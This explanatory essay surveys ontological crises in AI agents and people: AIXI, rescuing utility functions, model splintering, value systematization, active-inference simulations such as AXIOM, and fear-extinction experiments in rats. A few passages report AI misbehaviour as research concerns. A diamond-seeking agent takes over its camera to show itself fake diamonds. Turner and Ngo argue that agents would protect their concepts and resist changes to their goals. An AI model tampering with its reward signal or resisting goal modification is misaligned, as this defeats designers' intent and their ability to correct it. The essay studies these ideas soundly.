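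Watching what an agent does will not solve the problem. The agent acts on its estimates, so we cannot learn from its choices what it would want where those estimates are wrong. We also cannot learn from them how much it values the happiness of people it can never affect. Asking the agent has drawbacks too. If someone ranks possible worlds from pictures, they may overlook a massacre the pictures don't show, and a helper who learns from the rankings might conclude that they want massacres kept out of the news.

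A helper also has to choose a model. The person's own model may predict badly, but their values may be undefined in a better one. Depression is a milder example than ghosts. Many psychologists think it is a set of problems that reinforce one another, with no single underlying condition. A helper who models only those linked problems has no variable called "depression", but could still help someone who wants to be rid of it. That person might reasonably trust the helper's judgment of how depressed they are over their own.

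A sceptic can reply that few values depend on any one doubtful concept. Someone who stops believing in ghosts will usually go on protecting their family. But if they had justified honesty and family duty by the wishes of their ancestors' ghosts, they might no longer trust their sense of right and wrong. One could measure how much an agent's values depend on a concept by comparing its preferences before and after it loses the concept. If the only preferences that change are those stated in terms of the concept, the sceptic is right about that agent.

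### Goals defined on percepts

An agent can avoid the problem if its goal concerns only its own inputs. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter, tries to maximise the values arriving through its reward channel. It can replace a classical model of physics with a quantum one without changing this goal, because the set of possible inputs stays the same unless someone replaces its sensors. De Blanc notes that people and other animals also rely partly on learning from rewards.

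De Blanc rejects building agents to maximize reward, because designers care about the world and reward is only a proxy that an agent might tamper with. In Arbital's example, a version of AIXI that wanted camera images of diamonds would take control of its camera and show itself pictures of diamonds.

An agent could instead treat its percepts as evidence about the goal. A commenter on the Arbital page argues that an agent must first learn from its percepts what a word like "programmer" refers to. The agent could use the same learning process to work out what the word refers to under a new physics, so nobody would have to attach it to the new model by hand. This could prevent tampering only if the agent has learned the intended concept and not the signal that accompanies it. Feedback on the agent's outputs may not distinguish the two, since an agent that models the source of the feedback can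 do just as well as one that has learned the intended concept.

An experimenter could test percept-based goals by letting an agent revise its concepts and then giving it an easy way to alter its own sensors. The goal would almost certainly survive the revision. If the agent then altered its sensors and neglected the task, De Blanc's objection would hold. If it reliably left its sensors alone, percept-based goals would look more practical than De Blanc allows.

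### Evaluating in the original concepts

An agent could also use any model for prediction but keep assigning value in its original concepts. Dai thinks people do something similar, keeping their everyday concepts and values and using physics only when it helps with a particular prediction. They then don't have to decide which patterns of particles constitute pain.

Arbital describes a stricter version of the diamond-making agent, which can consider only universes made of classical atoms. If its experiments reveal quantum effects, its simplest remaining explanation is that an enormous computer made of classical atoms is simulating quantum physics and controlling what its camera shows. The agent will therefore try to make diamond in the universe outside the simulation and ignore the diamonds people wanted.

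Letting the agent believe in quantum universes would not help if its utility function gave them all the same value. Even if it assigned them a probability of 99.9%, nothing it did in those universes would change its utility, so it would make every choice based on the other 0.1%.

This failure occurs because the agent recognises carbon only if it is a basic element of its model. A commenter on *Ontological crisis in humans* points out that a concept need not be a basic element. When the change-collecting robot sees a coin, a physical process leads from the coin to the robot's judgement that a coin is there. A new model can describe that process in terms of particles. The robot could use the new model to work out what its old model would have concluded, and apply its old utility function to the result.

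This resembles keeping the old test for sweetness after sorting bushes by soil, and it works only where the old test gives a sensible answer. Dai doubts that people's everyday concepts would still work in a future where someone might have a vast number of copies or merge with others into a group mind. For example, the rule "Treat the self differently from other people" is unclear for someone with a thousand copies.

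To test whether people evaluate in their old concepts, researchers would need cases where an old and a new concept lead to different verdicts. If people who sincerely accept the new theory still judge by the old concept, that supports Dai's description. If they judge by the new one, they are using it to evaluate as well as to predict.

### Translating to the nearest new concept

Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, also by Yudkowsky, proposes that if X turns out to consist of Y, an agent should by default feel about Y as it felt about X. Suppose people valued warmth for its own sake and then learned that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Picturing moving particles gives them no feeling of warmth, because their emotions respond to a built-in picture of the world, not a learned one. Yudkowsky says they have lost nothing, because the heat is still there in warm water and they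 can learn to associate that heat with the picture of moving particles.

Consistency alone doesn't establish this claim about what an agent should do. An agent that stopped caring about warmth would be just as consistent as one that valued the motion of particles. Yudkowsky appeals to people who have not yet settled on either, arguing that it makes little sense to end up with a utility function that is zero everywhere.

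Dai takes that outcome more seriously. People dislike arbitrary moral rules, but evolution built their everyday models piecemeal, so there may be no translation principled enough to satisfy them. One commenter saw the opposite problem, that too many translations would be acceptable.

The heat example makes the rule look easier to apply than it is. *Ontological Crises* (2018), a blog post, criticizes writers on the subject for usually choosing examples where people can see fairly easily how they would want to resolve the crisis. Yudkowsky does discuss harder cases, in which the old value does not determine the new ones, as with splitting "red berry". If people had valued the "heat" of chili peppers along with the heat of a fire, they would have to decide whether both still counted. A diamond-making agent that learned about neutrons would have to decide whether carbon-14, which forms the same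 bonds as ordinary carbon but is heavier, counts as carbon. Yudkowsky compares this to asking how much to care about chimpanzees, which have only some of the mental abilities that make up a person.

The nearest concept can also be the wrong one. People once explained heat by a fluid called caloric. Someone who had come to value caloric itself could look for the most similar thing in modern physics, which might be electricity. Yudkowsky proposes to "rewind and rescue", which here means dropping the caloric theory and returning to the earlier liking for warmth. Likewise, someone who believed that "right" means "what God wants", and then lost faith, could return to the moral feelings they had before adopting that theory. De Blanc's method cannot do this, because it starts from the latest utility function and keeps no record of how the agent arrived at it.

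It is hard to say how far an agent should rewind. Yudkowsky imagines Alice, who believes in private property and then realises that her body constantly exchanges atoms with the air. Her belief didn't rest on a factual mistake, so she may prefer to restate it in terms of atoms. Other convictions that people now prize grew partly out of beliefs that many of them no longer hold. Yudkowsky's example is the role of Christian theology in the movement against slavery. An agent that discarded every such conviction might lose much of what it cares about most.

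An experiment could distinguish the two kinds of translation. Researchers could teach people that a fictional substance causes a pleasant effect, let them become attached to the substance, and then reveal that it doesn't exist. If people transferred their attachment to whatever most resembled the substance, that would suggest they look for the nearest concept. If they transferred it to the real cause of the effect, that would suggest rewinding. The experiment would show what people do, but that would be evidence for Yudkowsky's rule only if their considered reactions are the right guide.

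### Treating the old concept as evidence

Stuart Armstrong uses the term "model splintering" for what happens when a new model leaves an old concept or goal without a clear meaning. In *“Generalised” models*, he gives the example of someone in the 1980s who was a Croatian, a communist and a Yugoslav nationalist. Such a person could have strong but underdefined preferences, and seldom had to choose between these loyalties until Yugoslavia broke up.

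Suppose again that the berry agent has met red berries only by the stream and no other berries there, but that it now values red berries at 10 each for their own sake and all other berries at 0. It then refines its model so that colour and location are separate properties. All its old values fit the formula

value = 10 × (w × red + (1 − w) × streamside)

where "red" and "streamside" are each 1 if the berry has that property and 0 if not, and w is any number from 0 to 1. The agent then finds a red berry on a hilltop. The formula gives it a value of 10w, which could be anything from 0 to 10.

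Translation would require the agent to choose one value of w. The agent could instead treat its old values as evidence about what it, or its designers, meant. If it considered all values of w equally likely, it would value the hilltop berry at 5. A cautious agent might value the berry at 0, the lowest value any version of the formula gives it, or ask someone. It could still gather red streamside berries as usual, because every version values them at 10. Armstrong's approach would make an agent careful only where the candidate goals disagree.

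The order of discoveries also matters. If the agent had met hilltop berries while it still sorted only by colour, it would have extended its goal to all red berries without noticing an alternative. When it later began to track location, the goal would have seemed unambiguous. To avoid this, Armstrong proposes comparing each new model with the situation in which the agent first learned its goal, rather than with the most recent version of that goal.

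This formula omits most candidate goals, such as "red, except for the next berry I find", which also fits the agent's old values. To exclude such goals, the agent needs a standard for which extensions are natural, and Armstrong's definition leaves much of this to an unspecified measure of simplicity. *Implications of automated ontology identification* raises a related puzzle. If an agent could learn to translate concepts from a limited set of factual answers, and translating them required an understanding of human values, it would be unclear where that understanding came from. One commenter answered that it came from assuming there is a true boundary to find.

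An agent can also make mistakes without detecting any conflict. A program that has seen only black cats and white dogs may sort animals by colour and classify a white cat as a dog. Its concepts haven't changed, so a check triggered by new concepts would miss the mistake.

One defence of the approach is that an agent doesn't need a goal defined in every possible universe. People start with a few moral rules of thumb and extend them as new cases come up. An agent might do well enough if it could extend its goal to the next new case and recognise when to ask for help.

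The berry example would make a good test. An experimenter could train an agent while two properties always occur together, then separate them. An agent behaving as Armstrong proposes would pause or ask at the first hilltop berry rather than confidently pursue either property. In people, the corresponding sign might be feeling torn only when properties that used to occur together no longer do.

### Values that sit in feelings

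Some people doubt that a change of concepts reaches our deepest values. On this view, people ultimately seek to feel loved, safe and competent. The brain works out these feelings from patterns in experience, starting with simple ones such as a caregiver's smile. It keeps this process fairly separate from a person's theories about the world, because it would be dangerous if people could easily talk themselves into feeling safe. Concepts help people predict how to get these feelings, so a failure of concepts can upset someone's plans without changing what they want.

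Wentworth's missing person is a counterexample to the theory, because someone who wants that person to be living happily wants more than to feel reassured about it. A defender could say that caring about distant people is itself a way of feeling connected or good, but then the theory would fit almost any preference and be hard to find evidence against. The patterns behind the feelings may also come to depend on concepts. An infant responds to a smile, but an adult can feel unloved because of what they believe a partner's silence means.

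A feeling may not be enough to sustain a value. In *Ah Motiva 2* (2025), the researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen describes meeting a friend after their old ways of being together have become unfamiliar. Seeing the friend may bring a moment of warmth, but the warmth can fade without reviving the friendship. Benson-Tilsen concludes that a human value is not located in any one concept, plan or piece of the brain. Writing about decision-making, the philosopher Sara Aronowitz similarly argues in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* that values reside only partly in stored rewards and estimates of future reward. If they also reside in the possibilities an agent distinguishes, changing its concepts could alter its values even if every stored reward stayed the same.

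Researchers could test the view that values reside in feelings by recording people's feelings and choices before and after they revise a concept. If both stayed the same, or changed together, the result would be consistent with the view. If people felt the same about a situation but chose differently, even when they expected the same feelings to follow, something other than feelings must have guided them. The rats that kept approaching a lever after researchers had changed the value of the food provide only partial support, because their behavior shows that a response can persist but doesn't show that the response was the goal.

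### Value systematization

Richard Ngo, in *Value systematization*, describes how an agent's values could also change while its concepts still work. The agent comes to treat several existing values as special cases of a simpler, broader one. For instance, someone who dislikes many separate ways people harm nature may become an environmentalist, and may then object to kinds of damage they had never considered.

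Ngo compares this to science, where general relativity made Newton's mechanics a special case. A scientist weighs simplicity against fit to the data, while an agent revising its values weighs simplicity against preserving what it already cares about, which Ngo calls conservatism. Utilitarians mostly favour simplicity. They begin with much the same moral intuitions as other people, replace most of them with the aim of maximising welfare, and accept conclusions that others find repugnant.

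Systematization resembles a merge, except that the agent can keep the narrower concepts and use them to pursue the broader value. Ngo also describes the opposite process, value concretization. Suppose an AI has learned to value resources in general, and its developers then train it only on tasks where money is the sole resource. Valuing only money would earn just as much reward, and if it were also simpler, the broader value might disappear.

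Simplicity depends on the concepts an agent already uses. Ngo points out that it would be bizarre to value doing what God wants without believing in any god. Dropping a concept can therefore make the values that use it harder to keep, even if nothing has shown those values to be mistaken.

In the discussion that followed, one commenter argued that agents can adopt broader aims without a preference for simplicity or a change in their picture of the world. For example, an agent with a perfect world model that cares about two people, Alice and Bob, may find it convenient to aim for a stronger economy when it plans on a large scale. But it will want this only for their sake, and will drop the aim if it stops helping them. The commenter suggested that people can come to value such aims for their own sake because they never stop learning their values.

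They then argued about a single gear in a machine. The commenter held that if someone wants a particular gear to turn once a minute and understands the gear correctly, learning what the rest of the machine does gives them no reason to change that wish. Ngo replied that the person might come to care about "the gear that drives the piston", and not mind if someone swapped in a copy. This could be the simpler value if the gear is always losing and gaining atoms, because it is then unclear what counts as the same gear. The commenter said such a person would be finding out what they had valued all along.

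Ngo agreed with the commenter that a value doesn't change if it rests on an accurate concept and conflicts with nothing else. But every real agent has an incomplete model, and Ngo thinks most agents strongly prefer simplicity. The commenter thought this preference was weak even in people. The preference would also need a limit, because the simplest possible values are none at all. Ngo's essay relies on conservatism to set that limit, since an agent would find radically simplified versions of its goals alien. We don't know how much weight real agents give to simplicity and to conservatism. Ngo notes that people feel a strong urge to systematize their morals but almost none to systematize their tastes in food.

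Researchers could help settle the dispute by giving an agent a complete and accurate model of a small artificial world, keeping that model fixed, and continuing to train the agent to choose between its values. Once the agent had acquired a broad aim, they could put it in situations where that aim conflicted with the narrow values the aim came from. If the agent dropped the broad aim, the commenter's account would fit better. If it sacrificed the narrow values, that would show that values can be systematized without changing the world model.

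### New understanding, and concepts an agent protects

In *Does novel understanding imply novel agency values*, Benson-Tilsen asks whether gaining new concepts brings new values. Benson-Tilsen separates understanding (thought and concepts) from agency (goals, strategy and coherent action), and uses "values" to mean the kind of control found in minds that have large effects on the world. A thermostat controls a temperature, but it has no values in this sense.

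*The fraught voyage of aligned novelty* gives a reason to expect a connection between changes in a mind's concepts and its values. Some new ideas change how a mind works and how its abilities lead to effects, so an observer who had predicted those effects correctly might no longer be able to. A mind that gains much new understanding will probably also have large effects, and existing ideas about values do not explain what determines the direction of those effects.

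New effects need not mean new values, however. A berry agent that learns to plant seeds could transform a whole valley while still wanting only sweet berries. One could test this by creating a situation where planting leaves it with fewer sweet berries. If it kept planting even though it could predict the loss, it would have come to value planting itself. If it stopped, it had only learned another way to get sweet berries.

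An agent may also have some control over which concepts it loses. The researcher Alex Turner argues that an agent that understands its own motives would try to protect the concepts its values depend on. An agent that cares about diamonds could foresee that it would make fewer of them if it stopped recognising them, so it has a reason to avoid learning in ways that would erase the concept. Ngo similarly expects agents to resist radical changes to their goals.

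An agent can protect a concept only if it can foresee the change and influence it. Evidence tests determine whether two berry concepts are merged, regardless of how much the agent would mind losing either. Training can also alter a neural network without giving it control over what it learns. An agent that refused to give up a false concept might make worse predictions, but it could avoid this by keeping the old concept for evaluation and using a better model for everything else.

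Researchers could test Turner's argument in an agent that chooses some of its own experiences. They would give it two concepts that are equally useful for prediction, only one of which matters to its goals, and offer it lessons that would erase one or the other. If the agent protects its values, it should be more likely to avoid the lessons that would erase the concept that matters to its goals.

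## Simulated agents that grow and prune their models

Some of the changes in these thought experiments also happen in simulated agents. These agents are easier to study than animals or large neural networks because a researcher can read every concept, forecast and preference in their models before and after a change. The agents below all use active inference, form concepts as they learn, and can simplify their models later. They differ in how closely their values depend on their concepts.

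### Naming animals

Smith and colleagues simulated an agent that sees an animal and then names it. The animal is one of four kinds of bird or four kinds of fish, which differ in size, colour, and whether they have wings or gills. The agent can give a specific name, such as "hawk", or answer "bird" or "fish". A wrong answer ranks lowest in its preferences, so the general answer is the safe choice when it is unsure.

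The agent has a spare column to fill in for each kind of animal it has not learned yet. While it learns, it only watches. It cannot give answers and gets no feedback about what it sees.

Smith and colleagues started the agent with different gaps in its knowledge, showed it 2,000 animals and then tested its answers. They ran each version eight times.

| What the agent had to learn | Accuracy afterwards |
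|---|---|
| One kind of fish | 100% |
| One bird and one fish | 98.75% on average |
| All four birds | 92.5–98.8% in six runs, 72.5% in two |
| All eight kinds, starting from "bird" and "fish" | 93–98% in seven runs, 84.4% in one |
| All eight kinds, starting from nothing | 81.2% on average, ranging from 68.8% to 91.3% |

The single fish took only about 50 trials to learn. In the weakest runs with birds, the agent had formed too broad a concept. For instance, it mistook most parrots for hawks because it had learned only that there are large birds. Splitting "bird" and "fish" into specific kinds worked better than learning all eight kinds from scratch.

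None of this learning could change the agent's preferences, which the designers had written in a separate table of outcomes. An agent that already knew all eight animals always gave the correct specific name, while one that could tell only wings from gills always answered "bird" or "fish". Both ranked the possible outcomes the same way, but they behaved differently because their different concepts led them to different forecasts.

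An agent whose preferences stay the same can still act on them badly. Agents that started with "bird" and "fish" began to give specific names after 50 to 100 trials, but their accuracy kept rising slowly for about another 1,000. During that time, they were confident enough to risk a wrong answer, the outcome they liked least. The problem lasts longer for an agent that has merged parrots with hawks, which expects the best outcome when it calls a parrot a hawk but gets the worst.

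The agent could also apply what it knew to an animal it had never seen. In another version of the task, it had to say whether an animal would be visible from a distance, which was true only of large, colourful ones. It knew seven of the eight animals, and the right answer was "yes" only for the whale shark. Shown a parrot for the first time, it answered "yes" on all 20 trials. Copying the answer for the most similar animal would not have been enough, because a parrot differs in just one feature from a whale shark, a hawk and a parakeet, and the right answer for the hawk and the parakeet was "no".

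### Searching rooms for a reward

Smith's agent could not control what it saw while learning. Neacsu, Mirza and colleagues (2022), in *Structure learning enhances concept formation in synthetic Active Inference agents*, simulated agents that choose where to look. Each agent moves between rooms and searches inside them, without knowing at first which room it has entered. A room is a grid of 16 squares with a colour that identifies it and a reward on one square. The agent starts near the middle and has four moves to find the reward before it moves to another room. Active inference represents how strongly an agent wants an outcome as a probability, and this agent's preferences make a reward about 20 times as probable as no reward.

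There are 16 rooms, but two pairs are identical in both colour and reward location, so an agent needs only 14 concepts. The researchers trained groups of 20 agents for different lengths of time, from 10 room visits to 250. Half of the agents then went through Bayesian model reduction, and all 120 made another 100 room visits with learning switched off.

Reduction compared several models of which colour goes with which room. One model had 16 distinct rooms, and another treated each identical pair as a single room. There were far too many possible models to search, so the researchers chose the candidates to reflect what agents had learned in training.

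Agents collected little reward at first because they were exploring, but they collected more per visit with training. Neacsu and colleagues also report that reduction improved the information agents gained and the reward they collected. However, this task favoured merging because the rooms in each identical pair had their reward on the same square, so one concept could predict it as well as two. If two rooms had shared a colour but not a reward location, merging them by colour would have left the agent with a single concept covering two possible reward locations.

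### A program that stores reward in its concepts

In both of those studies, the merges and splits had little chance to damage what the agent had learned about reward. *AXIOM* is a harder test, because it keeps its reward records inside the components it creates and merges. It learns to play simple video games from screen images, in 10,000 steps per game. Each game gives a reward of +1 for success, such as catching a bomb in a bucket, and −1 for failure.

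The program has four mixture models, each of which sorts its data into components. The first three supply information to the fourth.

| Mixture model | What it sorts | Example of a component | Maximum number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot | Pixels, by colour and position | One object on the screen | 32 |
| Identity | Objects, by colour and shape | "Bomb" | 32 |
| Transition | Movements between frames | "Falling" | 500 |
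| Recurrent | Whole situations | "Player moving up beside a red car" | 5,000 |

A component of the recurrent model describes an object's type, position and speed, the type and distance of the nearest other object, and the player's action. It also records which reward followed and how the object moved next. The program therefore stores what it has learned about the value of bombs in the recurrent components that involve them, not in the identity component "bomb".

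To choose an action, AXIOM simulates up to 512 sequences of moves and uses the recurrent model to predict the reward from each. It adds a bonus for sequences that should give it new information, then makes the first move of the best one. So its preference for reward is fixed, while its record of where reward comes from can change.

All four models use the same rule for adding a component. The program works out how well each existing component predicts a new data point, y, and finds the best one. It assigns y to that component if

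log p(y | best component) ≥ log p₀(y) + log α

where p₀(y) is the probability of y under an empty component. Otherwise it creates a new component, as long as it has room for one. A higher α should make new components more likely, as in the Chinese restaurant process.

As written, though, this rule gives no advantage to components that already have many members. Under the restaurant process, the berry agent would probably create "white berry" after meeting nine berries but not after thirty. Under AXIOM's rule with α at 1, it would create the concept even after nine thousand, because a new concept predicts the white berry better than any existing one.

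This readiness to add components produces many that cover a single event. In a game where the player has to stop a ball from leaving the screen, each miss may create a component for the exact spot where it happened. Every 500 frames, the program therefore tries to merge components of the recurrent model:

1. It generates imaginary situations from its own model.
2. It looks for pairs of components that predict each other's cases well, drawing on up to 2,000 components.
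3. It pools a pair and checks how well the new model predicts the reward and the next movement in the imaginary situations.
4. It keeps the merge if those predictions score at least as well as before, taking complexity into account, and otherwise undoes it.

The third step considers only reward and movement, so reward has more influence than it did in the merge test for streamside and hilltop berries, where gloss partly cancelled the evidence from taste. A test like AXIOM's would ignore gloss, but it could still accept a merge that slightly blurred the rewards if the pooled component predicted movement better. Because the situations are imaginary, any error in the program's reward records also affects the test.

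Merging components changes the rewards the program predicts, even without new data. Suppose a game has three possible rewards, −1, 0 and +1, and a new component starts with a count of 1 for each, as the program's settings suggest. After one punishment (−1), the component gives punishment a probability of 1/2 and predicts an average reward of −0.25. Merging two components adds their counts and subtracts the starting counts once, so that they aren't counted twice. If ten such components merged into one, it would give punishment a probability of 11/13 and predict an average reward of −0.77. It would also predict punishment in places between those where it happened.

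### What happens without merging

The researchers compared the full program with a version that never merged anything, and ran each ten times. The table gives the total reward over 10,000 steps, with the standard deviation across runs.

| Game | With merging | Without merging |
|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 ± 19 | −87 ± 12 |
| Bounce | 27 ± 13 | 8 ± 3 |
| Cross | −68 ± 36 | −34 ± 25 |
| Drive | −49 ± 4 | −67 ± 3 |
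| Explode | 180 ± 30 | 165 ± 14 |
| Fruits | 182 ± 21 | 141 ± 19 |
| Gold | 190 ± 18 | 45 ± 15 |
| Hunt | 206 ± 20 | 48 ± 13 |
| Impact | 189 ± 45 | 197 ± 21 |
| Jump | −55 ± 9 | −45 ± 5 |

Merging mattered most in Gold and Hunt, where the losses were nearly eight times the larger standard deviation. In these games the player can move freely in two dimensions, collecting some objects and avoiding others. Merging lets the program learn from a few coins what happens when it touches one, even in places it has never been, instead of having to learn this separately for each part of the field.

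In Cross, the player must cross a road without being hit by a car, and scores were better without merging. Scores varied so much between runs that the two versions overlapped. The difference is about two and a half times its standard error, which would be fairly good evidence from a single comparison but is weaker as one of ten.

*AXIOM* attributes this result to the bonus for learning. When the program merges its components, all the safe steps up the road fall into one component, which soon becomes too familiar to earn much of a bonus. Collisions with different cars are still unfamiliar, so the program seeks them out. Without merging, each position on the road has its own component, and the least familiar positions include the far side, where the reward is.

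If this is right, merging changed what the program sought without making its reward records less accurate. An agent that values novelty can change its behaviour after a merge because the merged concept is no longer novel. The researchers suggest that the timing of merges needs more study, since a merge that helps a program generalise may come too early for it to explore properly.

They also removed the bonus for learning altogether. The score in Cross then rose to −7 ± 3, the best of any version, but only because the player stopped trying to cross the road after its first few collisions. It would therefore never discover that its low expectations were wrong, like a berry agent that avoids white berries because they started with a value of zero. A better score in this game does not mean that the program had a more accurate model of where the reward was.

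AXIOM scored higher than two neural-network programs, BBF and DreamerV3, in six of the ten games. It tied with the better of them in two games and scored lower than both programs in Cross and Drive. The comparison covers only the first 10,000 steps. With 100,000 steps, BBF caught up in Hunt.

### When familiar objects change colour

In another test, the researchers changed the colour of every object and the background after 5,000 steps, but kept the rules and rewards the same. AXIOM's score often fell, then recovered quickly.

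The fall comes from the identity model, which sorts objects by colour and shape but not by reward, so it treats a familiar object in a new colour as a new type. The program's records of how objects move and what rewards they bring refer to the old types, so it has to learn both again for the new ones. The program keeps the old records, so its old predictions should return if the old colours did, although the researchers did not test this.

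The game Explode contains three kinds of object: the player's bucket, a bomber that moves along the top of the screen, and the bombs it drops. After the colours changed, the program created new types for the bucket and the bombs, but it mistook the recoloured bomber for the bucket. So a change of appearance can make an object lose its learned value or acquire one that belonged to something else. The second could be worse for an agent, because it would have no sign that the object was unfamiliar.

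The researchers could fix this in Explode by telling the program to ignore colour and identify objects by shape alone. The program then matched the recoloured objects to their old types, and its score did not fall. The fix made no difference in Hunt, where rewards and obstacles have the same shape, or in Fruits, where fruit and rocks have the same shape, because an agent that went by shape could not tell what to collect from what to avoid.

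A person also had to supply the repair, because the program could not find out for itself that colour had become unreliable and shape had not. The researchers suggest that it could use more clues, such as how an object moves. Reward might be another clue, since a recoloured fruit still brings +1, but the program would have to catch the fruit first.

When the researchers changed the objects' shapes instead, AXIOM mostly recognised them and carried on. BBF seemed unaffected by either change, but the researchers point out that it had probably learned too little by step 5,000 to lose much. Its result therefore does not show that neural networks keep their values better when appearances change.

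### Spare states in a simulated beam

*Cognitive behavior emerging in mechanical systems through reservoir encoding and active inference* (2026) applies the same ideas to engineering. Its agent controls a 1 kg mass on a simulated aluminium beam one metre long. The agent can put the mass in any of ten positions and tries to bend the beam as much as possible. The best position depends on whether the beam is clamped at the left end, the right end or both, and the clamping changes at random. The agent has to use three noisy sensors to infer which ends are clamped.

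In one version, the agent had five spare states to represent the three arrangements of clamps. Only the states that explained a recurring pattern acquired distinct predictions, and the rest stayed close to their starting point. Over 100 runs, agents with five states recognised the clamps and bent the beam about as well as agents with exactly three. The extra states did little harm here, whereas Smith's agent learned duplicate birds and fish when it had eight concepts for only two animals.

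At step 600, the agent also used Bayesian model reduction to drop four of the ten positions for the mass, based on how much time it had spent in each. It kept the unused clamp states and behaved almost exactly as before.

The agent's preferences had influenced what it dropped. It spent most of its time in positions that bent the beam, so those built up the highest counts, and the positions of little use for its aim were the easiest to remove. This is efficient as long as the aim stays the same. If an engineer later gave the agent a different aim, it might need one of the missing positions. Pruning a model in this way could therefore make an agent harder to redirect, even though it doesn't change the agent's current preferences.

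The beam agent's preferences also depend on its concepts in a way that the animal-naming agent's do not. It prefers a high level of bending, but what counts as high depends on the kind of sensor reading. Before the task begins, the agent takes 1,000 random actions, sorts the readings into clusters, and works out a separate scale for each cluster. Separate scales make sense because a beam clamped at both ends bends less than one clamped at a single end, and under a fixed scale, everything the agent did with the stiffer beam would count as a failure.

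The agent's preference is over an observation that it constructs from a learned grouping. If it later merged two clusters and pooled their scales, the same amount of bending could go from "high" to "low" even if its table of preferences did not change. Attaching preferences to observations would therefore not fully protect this agent. The study did not test such a merge because the clusters stayed fixed during the task.

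### Preferences that the designers fixed

In all of these studies, the designers set the agent's goal and supplied a signal that indicated success. Learning changed the agent's reward predictions, sometimes for the worse, but could not change its preference for a correct answer, a point or a bent beam. The agents therefore could not have had an ontological crisis about their final goals, so their success is not evidence that a goal defined by a learned concept would survive one.

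The agents also kept receiving feedback that corrected them. AXIOM recovered from the colour change because the game continued to award points for the recoloured objects. A stricter test would change the colours and hide the score at the same time. The program would then have to rely on what it had already learned, and researchers could see which objects it tried to catch. This would be closer to the situation of an agent that learns its goal from limited examples and later has to apply it without feedback.

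We also can't tell an agent's goal from its scores. A program whose goal was to score points would play Explode the same way as one whose goal was to catch bombs. We know AXIOM's goal is to score points because its designers wrote that into its planning rule. If an agent had learned its goal, we would have to test which of the two it was, for instance by removing the penalty for missing some of the bombs.

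Smith's agent could be used to test goals with only a small change. Its designers could give it a preference for being near hawks, and attach that preference to the hidden state "hawk" instead of to its feedback. In the runs where it learned only "large bird", it would presumably value being near parrots just as much as being near hawks.

The agent learns without labels, and Smith and colleagues found that it often put an animal in a different column from the one that stood for that animal in the program generating the data. This made no difference to its answers once they had matched each column to its animal. But if the designers attached the preference to column one before the agent had learned any animals, intending it for hawks, it might end up applying to minnows.

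The same could happen later in the agent's life. Smith and colleagues propose that, after reduction, an agent could wipe the columns it no longer needs and use them for new animals. Any preference stored with a column would have to be wiped too, or the next animal assigned to it would start with a value the agent had learned for something else.

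## Animal and human experiments on learned fear

Researchers can read a simulated agent's concepts and preferences from its tables, but they have to infer an animal's from its behaviour. Learned fear is easy to study this way because a rat can acquire it in a few minutes and shows it by freezing, which an observer can time.

### How fear returns

In Pavlovian conditioning, an animal receives a neutral signal, such as a tone, just before something that matters to it, such as a mild shock to the feet. After a few pairings, the tone alone makes the animal freeze. If the experimenter then keeps playing the tone without shocks, the animal gradually stops freezing, which is called extinction.

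In 1972 the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed that animals learn by correcting their predictions. In the simplest case, the animal has one prediction, V, for the tone, and updates it after each trial:

V_new = V_old + η × (R − V_old)

R is 1 if a shock comes and 0 if it doesn't, and η is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The difference in brackets is the prediction error. With a learning rate of 0.3, three shocks raise the prediction from 0 to about 0.66, and ten tones without shocks lower it to about 0.02. After that, only new pairings of tone and shock should raise it.

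But fear can return without new pairings of tone and shock, because time has passed (spontaneous recovery), because the animal has received a shock without the tone (reinstatement), or because it hears the tone in a different place from where extinction took place (renewal). The original prediction must therefore have survived in some form.

People also relapse after exposure therapy, which treats phobias by having them safely face what they fear. *Using computational models of learning to advance cognitive behavioral therapy* suggests that preventing relapse may be one of the therapy's biggest challenges. *A systematic review of spontaneous recovery in human fear conditioning* notes that researchers have often linked a stronger return of fear to mental health disorders.

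### Why a new latent cause protects the old fear

According to the latent cause theory, the sudden end of the shocks makes the animal infer a new cause, under which tones are harmless. The animal is unsure which cause is active, so it corrects each cause's prediction in proportion to that cause's probability. Suppose the old cause's shock prediction is 0.66, and the animal now gives that cause a 5% probability. With a learning rate of 0.3, a tone without a shock lowers the old prediction by about 0.01, compared with 0.2 if the old cause were the only one. The fear survives because the animal has almost stopped using the concept it belongs to. Some researchers call this "state-splitting", but the animal is creating a new concept, since the old cause keeps its past cases and its value.

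The theory explains spontaneous recovery by assuming that recently active causes are more probable. *Misclassification in memory modification in AppNL-G-F knock-in mouse model of Alzheimer's disease* (Huang, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) uses a Chinese restaurant process prior in which past trials count for less as time passes. Suppose a rat hears three tones with shocks one day and 24 without shocks the next, and each trial's weight is inversely proportional to its age. An hour after extinction, the first day's cause has a prior probability of about 0.5%, leaving aside any new cause. Thirty days later, the two sets of trials are almost equally old, so the probability rises to 11%.

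The tone sounds the same under both causes, so the rat cannot use it to tell them apart. A shock is far more likely under the old cause, so it is evidence for that cause, which would explain reinstatement.

### Thinning out the shocks

If a large surprise makes an animal infer a new cause, a series of smaller surprises might instead make it correct what it learned about the old one. *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* (Gershman, Jones and colleagues, 2013) tested this by giving some rats extra shocks during extinction.

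Each rat first heard three 20-second tones, each ending in a shock. The next day it heard 24 more tones. One group received no shocks that day. The "thinning" group received them with tones 1, 3, 6, 10 and 15, and the "denser" group with tones 1, 6, 10, 13 and 15. No rat received a shock with the last nine tones. The researchers tested some rats 30 days later and others after two reminder shocks without a tone. The table gives the share of the tone that rats spent freezing.

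| Test and group | Rats | End of extinction | At the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days later: no shocks | 16 | 24% | 28% |
| 30 days later: thinning | 16 | 30% | 22% |
| 30 days later: denser | 15 | 27% | 34% |
| After reminder shocks: no shocks | 8 | 13% | 54% |
| After reminder shocks: thinning | 12 | 26% | 32% |
| After reminder shocks: denser | 12 | 23% | 56% |

After the reminder shocks, freezing rose by 41 points in the no-shock group and 33 in the denser group, but by only 6 in the thinning group. The thinning and denser groups received the same number of shocks during extinction, so the number of shocks cannot explain the difference. But the thinning group also froze less before the tone began, so some of its advantage may come from less fear of the box.

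The 30-day result is weaker. The no-shock group froze only 4 points more than at the end of extinction, so there was little recovery to prevent. Much of the difference between the groups came from the thinning group, which froze 8 points less than at the end of extinction.

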